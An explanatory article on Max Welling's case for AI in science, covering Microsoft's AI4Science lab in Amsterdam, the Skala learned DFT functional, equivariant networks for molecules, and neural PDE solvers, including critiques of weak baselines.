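# Max Welling's case for AI in science and his Microsoft Research lab in Amsterdam

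## Welling's argument and the Amsterdam lab

Max Welling is a Dutch professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam who began as a physicist. According to his biography in the notice for a 2024 talk, *The Synergy between Machine Learning and the Natural Sciences*, he wrote his doctoral thesis on quantum gravity under the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, then moved to computer vision at Caltech and to machine learning under Geoffrey Hinton in London and Toronto. He was a professor at the University of California, Irvine, before coming to Amsterdam in 2013. In 2017 the chipmaker Qualcomm bought Scyfer, a company he had co-founded, and according to the Dutch trade publication Computable he spent four years helping to build Qualcomm's AI research. Microsoft hired him in 2021 to lead a new lab in Amsterdam. In 2024 he co-founded CuspAI, which uses AI to look for new materials.

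Welling believes that some of the most valuable work for AI is modelling nature, such as molecules, fluids and materials. Researchers call this field AI for science, and Microsoft named a team AI4Science after it. Welling was motivated by climate change and wanted to spend the second half of his career working on it. He thought computational chemistry could help reduce the problem, but he needed colleagues and a great deal of computing power to try.

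### The argument of July 2021

Welling made the case in a conversation with Christopher Bishop, a fellow physicist turned machine learning researcher who then directed Microsoft's research lab in Cambridge, England. The company published it on 20 July 2021 as a podcast, *Machine learning, molecular simulation, and the opportunity for societal good*. The two men built the argument between them, and not in order. Laid out as steps, it runs like this:

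1. Physics supplies the equations that govern molecules, but solving them costs too much. Bishop called molecular simulation "mind-bogglingly expensive". Welling put the same difficulty from the user's side: everything around us consists of molecules, and we cannot really predict their properties.
2. A conventional solver can produce training data for a neural network. This step is Bishop's. Data are usually scarce and costly to label, he said, but here more computation yields "as much perfectly labeled data as we wish".
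3. A network that has learned from those data can run new simulations faster, by many orders of magnitude. This is Bishop's step too.
4. A network learns molecules better if its design already contains some physics. This is Welling's contribution. A molecule keeps its properties when it turns around, and he and his colleagues had built that symmetry into their networks, a property known as equivariance.
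5. Fast predictions make it possible to search. Welling said that there are more possible molecules than atoms in the universe, and that only machine learning lets chemists search among them quickly.
6. Better molecules would do a lot of good. Welling spoke of catalysts that split water into hydrogen and oxygen with less energy, and of plastics that pollute less. Bishop spoke mostly of drugs.

So Bishop contributed the central inference, steps 2 and 3, and Welling contributed the modelling technique, the search and most of the climate case. There is little sign that they disagreed. In the abstract of his 2024 talk, Welling himself listed faster quantum chemistry and learned substitutes for physical solvers among the field's achievements.

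He also expected help from quantum computers, which are naturally suited to simulating quantum systems such as electrons, though none of the six steps depends on them. He imagined a learning algorithm that sends the hardest calculation to a quantum computer, receives the result and selects what to compute next. He thought this might be more than five years away, and fully error-tolerant machines more than ten.

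### Solvers and surrogates

Step 1 is based on Schrödinger's equation, which describes how electrons behave. The work of solving it grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists can solve it accurately only for small systems. Density functional theory (DFT), which Walter Kohn and his collaborators introduced in 1964 and 1965, avoids this by replacing the full description of all the electrons with their density, which is how concentrated they are at each point in space. The work then grows only with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons takes eight times the work.

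DFT is exact in principle, but one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known formula, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations to it. To predict experiments reliably, the error must be no more than about 1 kilocalorie per mole, a standard known as chemical accuracy. Existing approximations typically have errors 3 to 30 times that size, according to *Breaking bonds, breaking ground*, a Microsoft Research post announcing the company's own attempt to do better.

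Scientists model fluids and weather with partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how a quantity such as velocity or heat changes over space and time. Only simple cases can be solved with pen and paper, so a typical solver divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then calculates each step from the one before. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but requires more computation.

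A surrogate, or emulator, is a neural network used in place of such a solver. To make one, researchers run the solver many times, record its inputs and outputs, and train the network to predict the outputs from the inputs. For molecules, the usual surrogate is a machine-learned force field, which takes the positions of a set of atoms and predicts their energy and the forces on them. It is generally trained on DFT results.

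"Perfectly" in step 2 means that the label is exactly what the solver computed, and the solver may be wrong about the molecule. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that, in their own field, force fields and generative models that learn from DFT data inherit the limitations of DFT. The surrogate is faster than the solver but no more accurate, so the solver's wrong energies still send the wrong candidates to the laboratory.

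### A fifth paradigm

A year after the podcast, Bishop named the idea and placed it in the history of science. Jim Gray, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who had worked at Microsoft, had divided that history into four paradigms. People first observed nature and noticed regularities. From the seventeenth century, they wrote down theories, such as Newton's laws of motion, which covered far more cases than anyone had observed. In the twentieth century, computers solved the equations of those theories numerically where no exact solution was available. Around the turn of the twenty-first, scientists began to collect and analyse very large volumes of data. Each approach continued alongside the later ones.

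In *AI4Science to empower the fifth paradigm of scientific discovery*, published on 7 July 2022, Bishop proposed surrogates as the next paradigm. He began with the physicist Paul Dirac's 1929 remark that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Dirac's claim is the strongest form of step 1 of the argument. In Bishop's fifth paradigm, researchers train networks on numerical solutions of those equations.

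Machine learning was already part of the fourth paradigm, so the difference lies in where the data come from. A network that fits experimental data depends on experiments that someone has already done. It learns the noise and gaps in those data along with the pattern, but it can also pick up effects that no equation in use describes. A solver can generate as much clean training data as the computing budget allows, but a network trained on those data cannot learn physics that the solver leaves out.

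One of the two examples in Bishop's post fits the fifth paradigm well: Graphormer, a package from Microsoft's team in China, won a competition on modelling catalysts with data from more than 660,000 DFT simulations. The other, a drug discovery project with the company Novartis, belongs to the fourth paradigm, since Novartis's head of AI innovation, Iya Khalil, described it as learning from past experiments. Bishop had said in the podcast that most of Microsoft's drug work used experimental data and that he wanted to add simulation to it, so in 2022 the new paradigm was partly a plan. He acknowledged this, writing that surrogates had "a long way to go" before they were fast, robust and general enough for everyday use.

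### The lab, 2021 to 2023

Microsoft announced the Amsterdam lab in the same podcast. The University of Amsterdam (2021) described it as a satellite lab that would work on molecular simulation with Microsoft's researchers in Cambridge and Beijing. Welling started in September 2021 and kept his professorship, students and postdocs. His university group had about 50 researchers at the time, and he hoped joint projects would bring some of its students to Microsoft.

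The first hire was Rianne van den Berg, another physicist who had moved into machine learning. She had been a postdoc with Welling and had spent about three months at the Cambridge lab. Welling's scientific goal for the first years was to start developing software that could predict the properties of molecules, generate molecules with given properties, and search the space of possible molecules. This was modest compared with his hopes for the decade.

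The lab soon became part of AI4Science, a global team across the United Kingdom, China and the Netherlands that Bishop announced in a post in July 2022. In September, Bishop and new recruit Frank Noé announced a Berlin lab in *AI4Science in Conversation*. A group in Redmond, near Seattle, had joined by the following spring.

Bishop led this team, as he wrote in the post. The speaker list for a Microsoft event later that year, *The fifth paradigm of scientific discovery* (2022), also gives him as director, with Welling as vice president and distinguished scientist. But the University of Amsterdam called Welling head of the AI4Science programme in an interview of 20 April 2023, *Solving the climate problem with machine learning*. Microsoft's listing is better evidence of who ran a Microsoft team, and the university may have meant the Amsterdam office. Welling said in the interview that he works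 with a company because firms pay for research centres and bring scientists many of their interesting problems. He said Microsoft expected a profit in the long run, for instance if governments made it expensive to emit carbon dioxide and cheaper to remove it.

By then the work had spread well beyond molecules. Van den Berg (2023) listed drug discovery, the generation of materials, PDE surrogates and the theory of electrons in molecules as current topics in *AI4Science at Microsoft Research*, a talk she gave in Amsterdam that May. She presented two projects in more detail. In one, researchers trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on simulated protein structures. They found that the trained model could also serve as a force field and drive a simplified simulation in which proteins still folded. The other project concerned PDE surrogates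 whose network layers treat related quantities, such as pressure and wind, as one mathematical object.

### After October 2023

On 20 October 2023 Microsoft Research added an editor's note to Bishop's post, saying it had removed information about the Amsterdam lab "as those details have since changed". It gave no further explanation. The note is weak evidence that the lab closed, since the edited post still lists the Netherlands as one of the team's three countries.

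The change does coincide with the end of Welling's time in charge. In a 2025 article on CuspAI, the trade publication Computable reported that he had led Microsoft's Amsterdam lab until autumn 2023. No other source dates his departure from the lab. It is less clear when he left the company. The same article still describes him as a distinguished scientist at Microsoft, as does an undated profile, *Max Welling*, on his university group's site. His biography for the February 2024 talk lists no Microsoft post, past or present. A later biography, for the African machine learning meeting Deep Learning Indaba, lists partner and vice president at Microsoft among his previous appointments. He probably gave up the lab in autumn 2023 and left Microsoft then or later. The sources give no exact date and no reason.

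A team stayed in the Netherlands. Microsoft Research's (2022) web page for AI for Science, last modified on 16 December 2025, gives the team's locations as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany, and no longer includes China. It lists eleven people under the Netherlands, including Van den Berg. Bonnie Kruft, in the United Kingdom, is managing director, and Bishop's profile, *Christopher Bishop*, now describes him as the team's founder. The staff list gives countries but not cities, so it is unclear whether the eleven work in Amsterdam, or whether anything there still counts as a separate lab.

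### Skala

Skala, a neural network for the missing term in DFT, is the clearest sign of what the Dutch group has done since. Luise and colleagues published it in June 2025 and later replaced the first version with a better one. Welling is not one of the paper's 28 authors. Most of them are listed under Microsoft Research AI for Science, with no city, but according to the staff list seven are in the Netherlands. Those seven include three of the five joint first authors and two of the three corresponding authors, van den Berg and the theoretical chemist Paola Gori-Giorgi.

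Skala differs from a surrogate in that it leaves the DFT solver in place and supplies one part of it. Designers of functionals had long faced a trade-off. The cheap kind looks only at the density and related quantities at each point in space. The exact functional depends on distant points as well, so more accurate kinds, known as hybrids, bring in information about individual electron orbitals, at a cost that grows with at least the fourth power of the number of electrons. Skala takes the cheap inputs and learns the long-range dependence from data. It computes the exchange-correlation energy as

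$$E_{xc} = -\frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{6}{\pi}\right)^{1/3}\int \left(\rho_{\uparrow}^{4/3}+\rho_{\downarrow}^{4/3}\right) f_\theta(r)\,dr$$

where the two ρ are the densities of electrons with spin up and spin down. Without the factor f this is the textbook formula for exchange in a uniform cloud of electrons. The network supplies f, a correction at each point r that depends on the density elsewhere too. It is a tiny network by current standards, with 385,217 parameters.

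The training data came from wavefunction methods, which approximate the Schrödinger equation very closely but require far too much computation for routine use. Microsoft worked with Amir Karton, a chemist at the University of New England in Australia, to compute energies for small molecules, and the current version was trained on about 400,000 energy differences. The network first learned to give the right energies for fixed densities from an older functional. In a shorter second stage, it was trained on densities that the DFT solver produced using Skala, to match how chemists would use it.

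On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Luise and colleagues report a weighted average error of 2.80 kilocalories per mole for Skala, against 3.23 for the best hybrid they compared. Skala came first on 32 of the 55 sets. On the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its average error was 0.92 kilocalories per mole for the 183 molecules of a kind that the training data cover, which is within chemical accuracy. With the 17 harder molecules included, the error was 1.23. The test is fair in an important respect, because the team had removed from the training data every molecule of more than two atoms whose structure matched one in these two test sets.

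Skala has weak spots. Its error on the relative energies of different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms is 8.16, compared with 2.40 for the older functional B3LYP. It relies on a standard add-on for the weak attraction between separate molecules, and its measured successes are mostly in main-group chemistry, which excludes the transition metals that matter in many catalysts. The comparison also omits a class of functionals that require more computation. One of these reaches 2.47 on GMTKN55, though its designers had trained it on part of that benchmark. In Microsoft's own announcement, John Perdew, a physicist who designed several of the most widely used functionals, estimated that Skala's first version needed a tenth of the computation of a standard hybrid and said he thought it could be the first learned functional to compete for wide use.

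Skala gives mixed support to the 2021 argument. It supports the claim that a network can learn from computationally demanding solutions and then give nearly the same accuracy with little computation, and it targets the errors that surrogates inherit from DFT. But Luise and colleagues describe accurate energies as very scarce, because computing them takes heavy computation and specialist judgement, and small choices of method can spoil the result. Bishop's "as much perfectly labeled data as we wish" holds for ordinary DFT, but producing labels good enough to predict experiments took a dedicated project, which mostly covered small molecules. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) describes building Skala into an established program for simulating liquids and solids as well as single molecules, so chemists can now test how widely the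 result holds.

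## Molecules: building symmetry into neural networks

Welling's main technical contribution to the 2021 argument concerned symmetry. A water molecule has the same energy in any orientation, but a computer stores it as a list of coordinates, which change when the molecule rotates. An ordinary network treats the rotated molecule as a new input, so it has to learn from many examples that the energy stays the same. Welling prefers to build this fact into the network.

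On the Microsoft Research podcast, Welling traced the idea to theoretical physics, where researchers try to write equations that look the same to every observer. That principle helped show that electricity and magnetism are aspects of the same phenomenon, and it led Einstein to general relativity.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for the positions of the atoms, R for a rotation and f for the network. Two properties matter:

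$$f(Rx) = f(x)\ \text{(invariance)}, \qquad f(Rx) = R\,f(x)\ \text{(equivariance)}$$

An invariant network gives the same output when the input turns. An equivariant network gives an output that turns with the input.

A machine-learned force field needs both invariance and equivariance. When a molecule rotates, its energy, a single number, should stay the same, while the force on each atom, an arrow, should rotate with the molecule. To simulate a molecule, a program computes the forces, moves every atom a tiny step, and repeats this a great many times. The force is the slope of the energy as an atom moves, so a program that derives forces from an exactly invariant energy gets equivariant forces automatically. If the predicted energy depended even slightly on orientation, the forces would make an isolated molecule start to spin with nothing pushing it.

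Welling began this work with Taco Cohen, whom he calls its main driver. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, slide the same small filter across the whole picture. If a cat moves to the right, the network's internal maps move right too, so these networks were already equivariant to shifts, but they were not equivariant to rotations. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016), Cohen and Welling applied each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and another version also used the filters' mirror images. Their networks set records on two image benchmarks, with an error of 2.28% on rotated handwritten digits.

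They also explained why the inner layers should be equivariant and not simply invariant. An invariant layer discards the orientation of each feature, so later layers cannot determine whether the features fit together. A network for faces, for example, could not detect an upside-down mouth.

### A network for atoms

A molecule can turn by any angle, not just the quarter turns that suit a grid of pixels. Several earlier networks handled this with spherical harmonics, a family of functions on the sphere that take a lot of computation. Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling introduced a simpler network, EGNN, in *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2021). EGNN is a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points joined by links. It computes numbers, called messages, for each atom's links and uses them to update the atom.

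Each atom i has a position x and a list of features h, which at the start describes what kind of atom it is. A layer first computes a message for every pair of atoms:

$$m_{ij} = \phi_e\left(h_i,\ h_j,\ \|x_i - x_j\|^2,\ a_{ij}\right)$$

Here φₑ is a small neural network and a holds any extra information about the pair. The positions enter only through the distance between the two atoms, which no rotation or shift can change, so the message is invariant. The layer then moves each atom along the lines that join it to the others:

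$$x_i' = x_i + \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (x_i - x_j)\,\phi_x(m_{ij})$$

M is the number of atoms, and a second small network, φₓ, turns each message into a single weight. A positive weight pushes the atom away from its neighbour and a negative one pulls it closer. Finally the layer adds up the messages and updates the features:

$$h_i' = \phi_h\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}\Big)$$

For example, suppose two atoms are at (0,0) and (1,0), and the weight is 0.1. Subtracting the second atom's position from the first's gives (−1,0), so the first atom moves to (−0.1,0). Rotating the input by 90 degrees anticlockwise puts the second atom at (0,1). The distance is still 1, so the weight is still 0.1. The difference is now (0,−1), so the first atom moves to (0,−0.1), which is the earlier result rotated by 90 degrees. This holds for any weights, so the network has the symmetry before it is trained.

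Satorras and colleagues tested EGNN by having it predict the positions of five charged particles in a simulation 1,000 time steps later. Its mean squared error was 0.0071, against 0.0107 for a similar graph network without the symmetry. But much depended on how the designers built in the symmetry. Two older equivariant designs did worse than the plain network, with errors of 0.0155 and 0.0244, and took about 5 and 22 times as long to run as EGNN. Welling was a co-author of the slower one, the SE(3)-Transformer.

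Satorras and colleagues then tested EGNN on QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules whose properties chemists had computed with DFT. They left out the position updates, which had brought no improvement, so the network used only the distances between atoms. It predicted one measure of a molecule's energy with an average error of 11 millielectronvolts, about a quarter of the threshold for chemical accuracy, though the error was measured against DFT and not against experiment. Another network, DimeNet++, which also used the angles between atoms, had lower errors on 10 of the 12 properties, on a slightly different split of the data.

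Distances are the same in a molecule and its mirror image, so EGNN cannot distinguish the two from the positions of their atoms. This is correct for energy, which is equal in both, but it is a drawback for drugs, because a drug and its mirror image can act very differently in the body.

### Generating molecules

A year later the same three researchers, with Clément Vignac of EPFL in Lausanne, used EGNN to produce new molecules. Hoogeboom, Satorras and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Diffusion for Molecule Generation in 3D*, trained a diffusion model called EDM. During training they took a real molecule, with positions x and atom types h, and added random noise ε:

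$$z_t = \alpha_t\,[x, h] + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

As the step t increases, α falls towards zero and the molecule becomes almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy molecule and learns to predict the noise, ε. To generate a molecule, the program chooses how many atoms it will have, starts from pure noise, and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until positions and atom types remain. It then infers the bonds from the distances between atoms.

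The starting noise has no preferred direction, and EGNN's predictions rotate with its input, so the model generates every orientation of a molecule with equal probability. No probability distribution can spread evenly over infinite space, so the team handled shifts in position by keeping the centre of gravity at zero.

To measure what the symmetry contributed, Hoogeboom and colleagues replaced EGNN with an ordinary graph network. They trained this network once on the plain data and once with data augmentation, randomly rotating the training molecules. They generated 10,000 molecules in each run and counted how many were "stable", meaning every atom had the right number of bonds.

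| Model trained on QM9 | Stable atoms | Stable molecules |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, symmetry built in | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary network, random rotations | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| Ordinary network, no rotations | 97.0% | 63.2% |
| Real molecules in QM9 | 99.0% | 95.2% |

Random rotations closed less than half of the gap. On a second dataset of larger, drug-like molecules, the team reported only the share of stable atoms. EDM's lead on that measure was wider than on QM9. It scored 81.3%, against 77.7% with random rotations and 75.0% without them.

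A molecule can be stable without being useful or possible to make. The search that Welling described in 2021 also requires molecules with chosen properties, and EDM was much weaker at generating those. When the team specified the gap between two electron energy levels, the generated molecules missed it by 655 millielectronvolts on average, compared with 1,470 when the request was ignored. The network used to measure the gap had an error of only 64 millielectronvolts on real molecules, so most of the error came from EDM.

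None of this research was done at Microsoft. The EGNN paper came out in February 2021, before Welling joined the company, and lists all three authors at the University of Amsterdam. The EDM paper came out in March 2022, six months after he started at Microsoft, but lists him only at the university. Microsoft hired Welling partly for this line of research, and the university group continued it.

Later models have overtaken EDM. *Equivariant Neural Diffusion for Molecule Generation* (Cornet, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) keeps the built-in symmetry and lets the model learn how to add noise as well as remove it. Other papers take the symmetry out of the network's layers. *Scalable Non-Equivariant 3D Molecule Generation via Rotational Alignment* (Ding and Hofmann, 2025) learns a rotation that aligns each molecule with the others, then trains an ordinary diffusion model on the aligned molecules.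 This model matched the quality of the best equivariant models, and training and sampling were more efficient. *Frame-based Equivariant Diffusion Models for 3D Molecular Generation* (Guo, Liu and Forré, 2025) attaches a set of axes to the molecule and describes the atoms relative to them. This makes the whole system exactly equivariant, while the network inside it can be a flexible transformer, the design behind large language models. The system beat every equivariant model it was compared with and generated molecules nearly twice as fast as EDM. Guo and Liu did this work at the University of Amsterdam, Liu in the machine learning lab where Welling is a professor.

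### Does the symmetry still help at scale?

Built-in symmetry is most useful when data are scarce, because the network does not need examples to learn it. But Bishop's part of the 2021 argument, that solvers make molecular data plentiful, weakens the case for building symmetry in. The more data a solver can supply, the less a network gains from built-in symmetry, and the more its speed on large computers matters.

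Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, including Cohen, tested this directly at Qualcomm in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one that they designed to resemble it as closely as possible. The task was to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide, using 400,000 simulated scenes.

When trained on few scenes, the equivariant transformer did much better than the standard one. Augmentation closed this gap, provided that the standard transformer trained on the data thousands of times over. Even with practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer still had about half the error of the standard one at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

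Brehmer and colleagues studied only colliding objects, not molecules, and their largest computing budget was about a millionth of what the biggest language models of the time used. Their fitted curves slowly approach each other and would meet at around 10²⁷ operations if the trend continued, but the difference in slope is within the margin of error, so this is only a hint. A more practical problem is that they counted operations rather than hours. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently, so a laboratory that pays by the hour might still do better with the standard design.

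Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs chose the standard design, without built-in symmetry, for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules they bind (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024). Its predecessor had described each amino acid with its own reference frame. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* describes AlphaFold 3 as instead using a diffusion model with a transformer that works directly on raw atomic coordinates. Brehmer and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariant designs and relied on augmentation. This is strong evidence that a leading scientific model can do without built-in symmetry. It is weaker evidence about force fields, because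 AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure and does not have to supply accurate forces for a long simulation.

Until recently, the best designs for force fields were equivariant. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a transformer called TransIP to respect the symmetry without building it into the layers. They used Open Molecules 2025, a large and varied dataset made for training force fields. TransIP performed about as well as the best equivariant force fields. It also did 40% to 60% better than a model trained with ordinary augmentation, across several sizes of dataset. So even with a large dataset, training the model to respect the symmetry worked better than only rotating the examples.

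Researchers have not settled on one approach. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) continues the work on force fields without built-in symmetry. *Train for Accuracy, Execute at Scale* (October 2026) covers how to run large equivariant force fields efficiently, and cites several recent efforts to speed up the operations that take the most compute. If these efforts succeed, they will weaken the main practical objection to equivariance, which is the amount of compute it requires.

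Welling has come to partly agree with the critics. In February 2026 the podcast Latent Space, in *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, asked him why researchers should not just use augmentation. He first gave the classic answer, that augmentation is never exact because exactness would take an infinite number of rotated copies, but then conceded that it sometimes works even better than built-in symmetry. He attributed this to equivariance restricting the weights before training starts, which can make it harder for training to find a good solution. He described the choice as a trade-off between data and inductive bias, and warned that a bias that is not quite right limits how good the model can become. EGNN's inability to distinguish mirror images is an example of such a limit. He also said that designs must scale unless the dataset is tiny.

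He still held to the principle, saying that if you know a symmetry is there, it is hard to imagine there is no way to use it. The results from TransIP and from Guo and colleagues support him, since both use the symmetry without constraining the network itself. They do not support the stronger view that symmetry should be built into every layer. The case for doing so is strongest where accurate data are still hard to obtain, as they were for Skala.

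### Physics as a source of new designs

By 2026 Welling was arguing more broadly that physics can supply ideas for AI in general. He presented this argument that April in *From Physics to AI to Materials; A Journey from Foundations to Impact*, his keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. The abstract for his June talk of the same title, at the Dutch physics institute AMOLF, states that "spontaneous symmetry breaking may be at the root of modern AI" and that generative AI and the physics of heat share almost the same mathematics.

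Spontaneous symmetry breaking happens when the laws are symmetric but the outcome is not. A pencil balanced on its tip can fall in any direction, but it ends up pointing in only one. In a large system such as a magnet, all directions have the same energy, so changing the direction gradually from place to place takes very little energy. These gradual changes, called Goldstone modes, can travel a long way as waves.

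Welling thinks something similar can carry information through a neural network. The evidence comes from *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (Iqbal, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. A signal that passes through many layers tends to die out or become chaotic, and designers usually prevent this with shortcuts between layers and by rescaling the numbers. Iqbal and colleagues removed both aids. They gave each unit a complex number, which has a size and an angle, and made the inner layers equivariant, so that turning all the angles at the start by some amount turns all the angles at the end by the same amount. The tasks had no such symmetry, so equivariance served only to carry information.

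The outcome depends on how large the random starting weights are. Below a threshold, all the sizes shrink to zero and the information disappears. Above it, the sizes settle at a fixed value and the angles persist. In very wide networks, the average angle between the signals from two inputs stays exactly the same from layer to layer. The link between them weakens, but slowly enough to last for tens of layers.

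The experiments supported this theory. Networks of 100 layers learned to classify pictures of clothing once the weights passed the threshold, while ordinary networks without the usual aids trained poorly. The team also tested memory by having recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, repeat ten symbols after a delay. Only the equivariant version ever solved the task with delays of up to 200 steps. In another test, the networks read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, in scrambled order. Equivariant versions beat ordinary ones of every size but did not set a record.

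Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple benchmarks. Their results show that broken symmetry can replace the usual aids in small networks, but not that today's large models work this way, as "the root of modern AI" would require. The paper does not test a language model. The abstract also suggests that such memory channels help with reasoning, but none of the experiments support that.

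Adding noise to a molecule, as EDM does in training, destroys order and raises entropy, like a drop of ink spreading through water. A diffusion model learns to reverse that process. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 in *Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, so at least one very successful AI design has already come from physics.

Welling developed the connection in a course he taught near Cape Town, which grew into a textbook, *Generative AI and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2026), written with Lars Holdijk and Sirui Lu. Stochastic thermodynamics is the modern theory of systems out of equilibrium, such as molecules jostling in a liquid. Welling told Latent Space that its mathematics is identical to that of generative AI, and that machine learning researchers could borrow theorems they rarely discuss. The most concrete use he names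 in the June abstract is estimating the free energy of a molecule as it binds to a target, which determines how tightly a drug holds on to a protein. That would give chemists a better tool, but for new AI designs he has so far offered the shared mathematics and the precedent of diffusion models. In August 2026 he added networks that compute with waves as another candidate, in the TWIML AI podcast episode *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling*.

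## Physical equations and weather: replacing slow solvers

Welling's case centred on molecules, but he expected learned models to replace slow solvers in other fields too. In *Deep Learning for Scientific Computation*, a talk at EPFL in Lausanne, Welling (2022) used neural PDE solvers to argue that the disruption might be "much broader than molecular simulation". Faster PDE solvers would matter to engineers and weather forecasters as well as chemists.

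### Three ways to use physics

Researchers can train a neural network on a solver's output, put an equation into its training loss, or build a symmetry into its architecture. Many networks combine these methods.

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, has the equation in its loss, the score that training tries to reduce. The network takes a time t and a place x and outputs the quantity u there. If the equation is ∂u/∂t = F(u) and the starting state is u₀, the loss is roughly

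$$L = \text{average}\left|\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} - F(u)\right|^2 + \text{average}\left|u(0,x) - u_0(x)\right|^2$$

with a similar penalty at the edges of the region. A PINN needs no solver data, but a basic one has to train again for every new starting state, and this makes it slow. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, who work on plasma physics at Princeton, compare the times in a review of the field. According to McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, a PINN usually takes hours or days to reach good accuracy, while a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. PINNs have had some success with inverse problems, such as inferring an unknown coefficient from measurements.

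As with molecules, symmetry is built into the network's architecture. *Clifford Neural Layers for PDE Modeling* (2022), part of the work Van den Berg presented in her 2023 talk, builds in a related geometric structure. At each point, a fluid has a pressure, which is a number, and a velocity, which is a vector. Ordinary networks store these as separate channels and can mix them in any way. A Clifford algebra combines them into one object, a multivector, and fixes how two multivectors multiply. In the plane, a multivector has the form a + b e₁ + c e₂ + d e₁e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the two directions, each squares to 1, and e₁e₂ = −e₂e₁. The Clifford layers use this product inside convolutions and Fourier transforms. In three dimensions, the electric and magnetic fields also fit into a single multivector.

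Bishop's fifth paradigm is based on training models on a solver's output, and Welling and his colleagues used the same approach for their best-known PDE solver.

### A neural solver, step by step

Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, used a graph neural network, like EGNN, but its points are the cells of a grid instead of atoms. Each cell i starts with its recent values u, its position x, the time, and the coefficients θ of the equation. The network turns these into features f and computes a message from each neighbouring cell j:

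$$m_{ij} = \phi\left(f_i,\ f_j,\ u_i - u_j,\ x_i - x_j,\ \theta\right)$$

A simple conventional solver estimates a slope by dividing the difference in value between two cells by the distance between them. The message contains both quantities, so the network can learn this rule or a better one. Brandstetter and colleagues show that several classical methods are special cases of their design. The network also takes the equation's coefficients as input, so one network can handle a family of equations.

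After several rounds of messages, the network predicts multiple time steps at once. This is faster than predicting them one by one, and it requires the network to use its own output as input less often.

That feedback is the main difficulty. In ordinary training the network starts from a correct state, but in use it starts from its own last prediction, which is slightly wrong. The errors grow until the simulation fails. Brandstetter and colleagues therefore ran the network for one step during training, fed the imperfect result back in, and trained it to produce the correct state after the next step. They adjusted the weights using only the second step's error. Using both errors seemed less stable, though they were not sure why. Adding random noise to the inputs, an older remedy, made the predictions less accurate.

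Most of their tests used equations in one dimension of the form

$$\partial_t u + \partial_x\left(\alpha u^2 - \beta\,\partial_x u + \gamma\,\partial_{xx} u\right) = \delta(t,x)$$

where δ is an outside force. Different coefficients give the heat equation, Burgers' equation, in which waves steepen into shocks, and the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow water. The training data were 2,096 simulations from WENO5, a standard method for shocks, on a fine grid. The team then compared the network with WENO5 on coarser grids.

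| Test | Grid cells | WENO5 error | Network error | WENO5 time | Network time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation with shocks | 100 | 2.02 | 1.55 | 1.9 s | 0.09 s |
| Burgers' equation with shocks | 40 | 9.63 | 1.47 | 1.7 s | 0.08 s |
| Mixed equations | 100 | 4.71 | 4.26 | 4.8 s | 0.09 s |
| Mixed equations | 40 | 15.94 | 3.70 | 4.4 s | 0.09 s |

The network was more accurate and about 20 to 50 times faster. On a wave equation with 100 grid points, a conventional pseudospectral solver had a smaller error than the network, 0.004 against 0.137, but with 40 points the solver failed badly while the network's error was 0.042. In longer runs of Burgers' equation, the network drifted away from the correct solution after about eight seconds of simulated time, twice the length of the training simulations.

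The speed comparison in the table is seriously flawed because the conventional solvers were not optimised. Brandstetter and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they wrote these solvers themselves and that optimised versions run orders of magnitude faster.

### Weak baselines

McGreivy and Hakim found that this problem was common. They searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related PDE and compared its speed, or a stand-in for speed, with that of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, four that it did worse, and two that the results were similar or mixed. They excluded PINNs because standard solvers were already known to beat them.

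They judged the main result of each of the 76 articles by two rules. A fair comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because any solver runs faster on a coarser grid. It must also use a numerical method that is efficient for the equation. Sixty articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and 14 satisfied both.

The two physicists also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In nine cases the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the original baseline, and in seven it beat the machine learning method. The most cited article in the sample introduced the Fourier neural operator, a popular network for PDEs, and claimed it was up to 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver. But the article's comparison ran that solver on a much finer grid than it needed to match the network's accuracy. Against a better method at similar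 accuracy, the network was seven times faster, with the network running on a graphics processor and the solver on a laptop.

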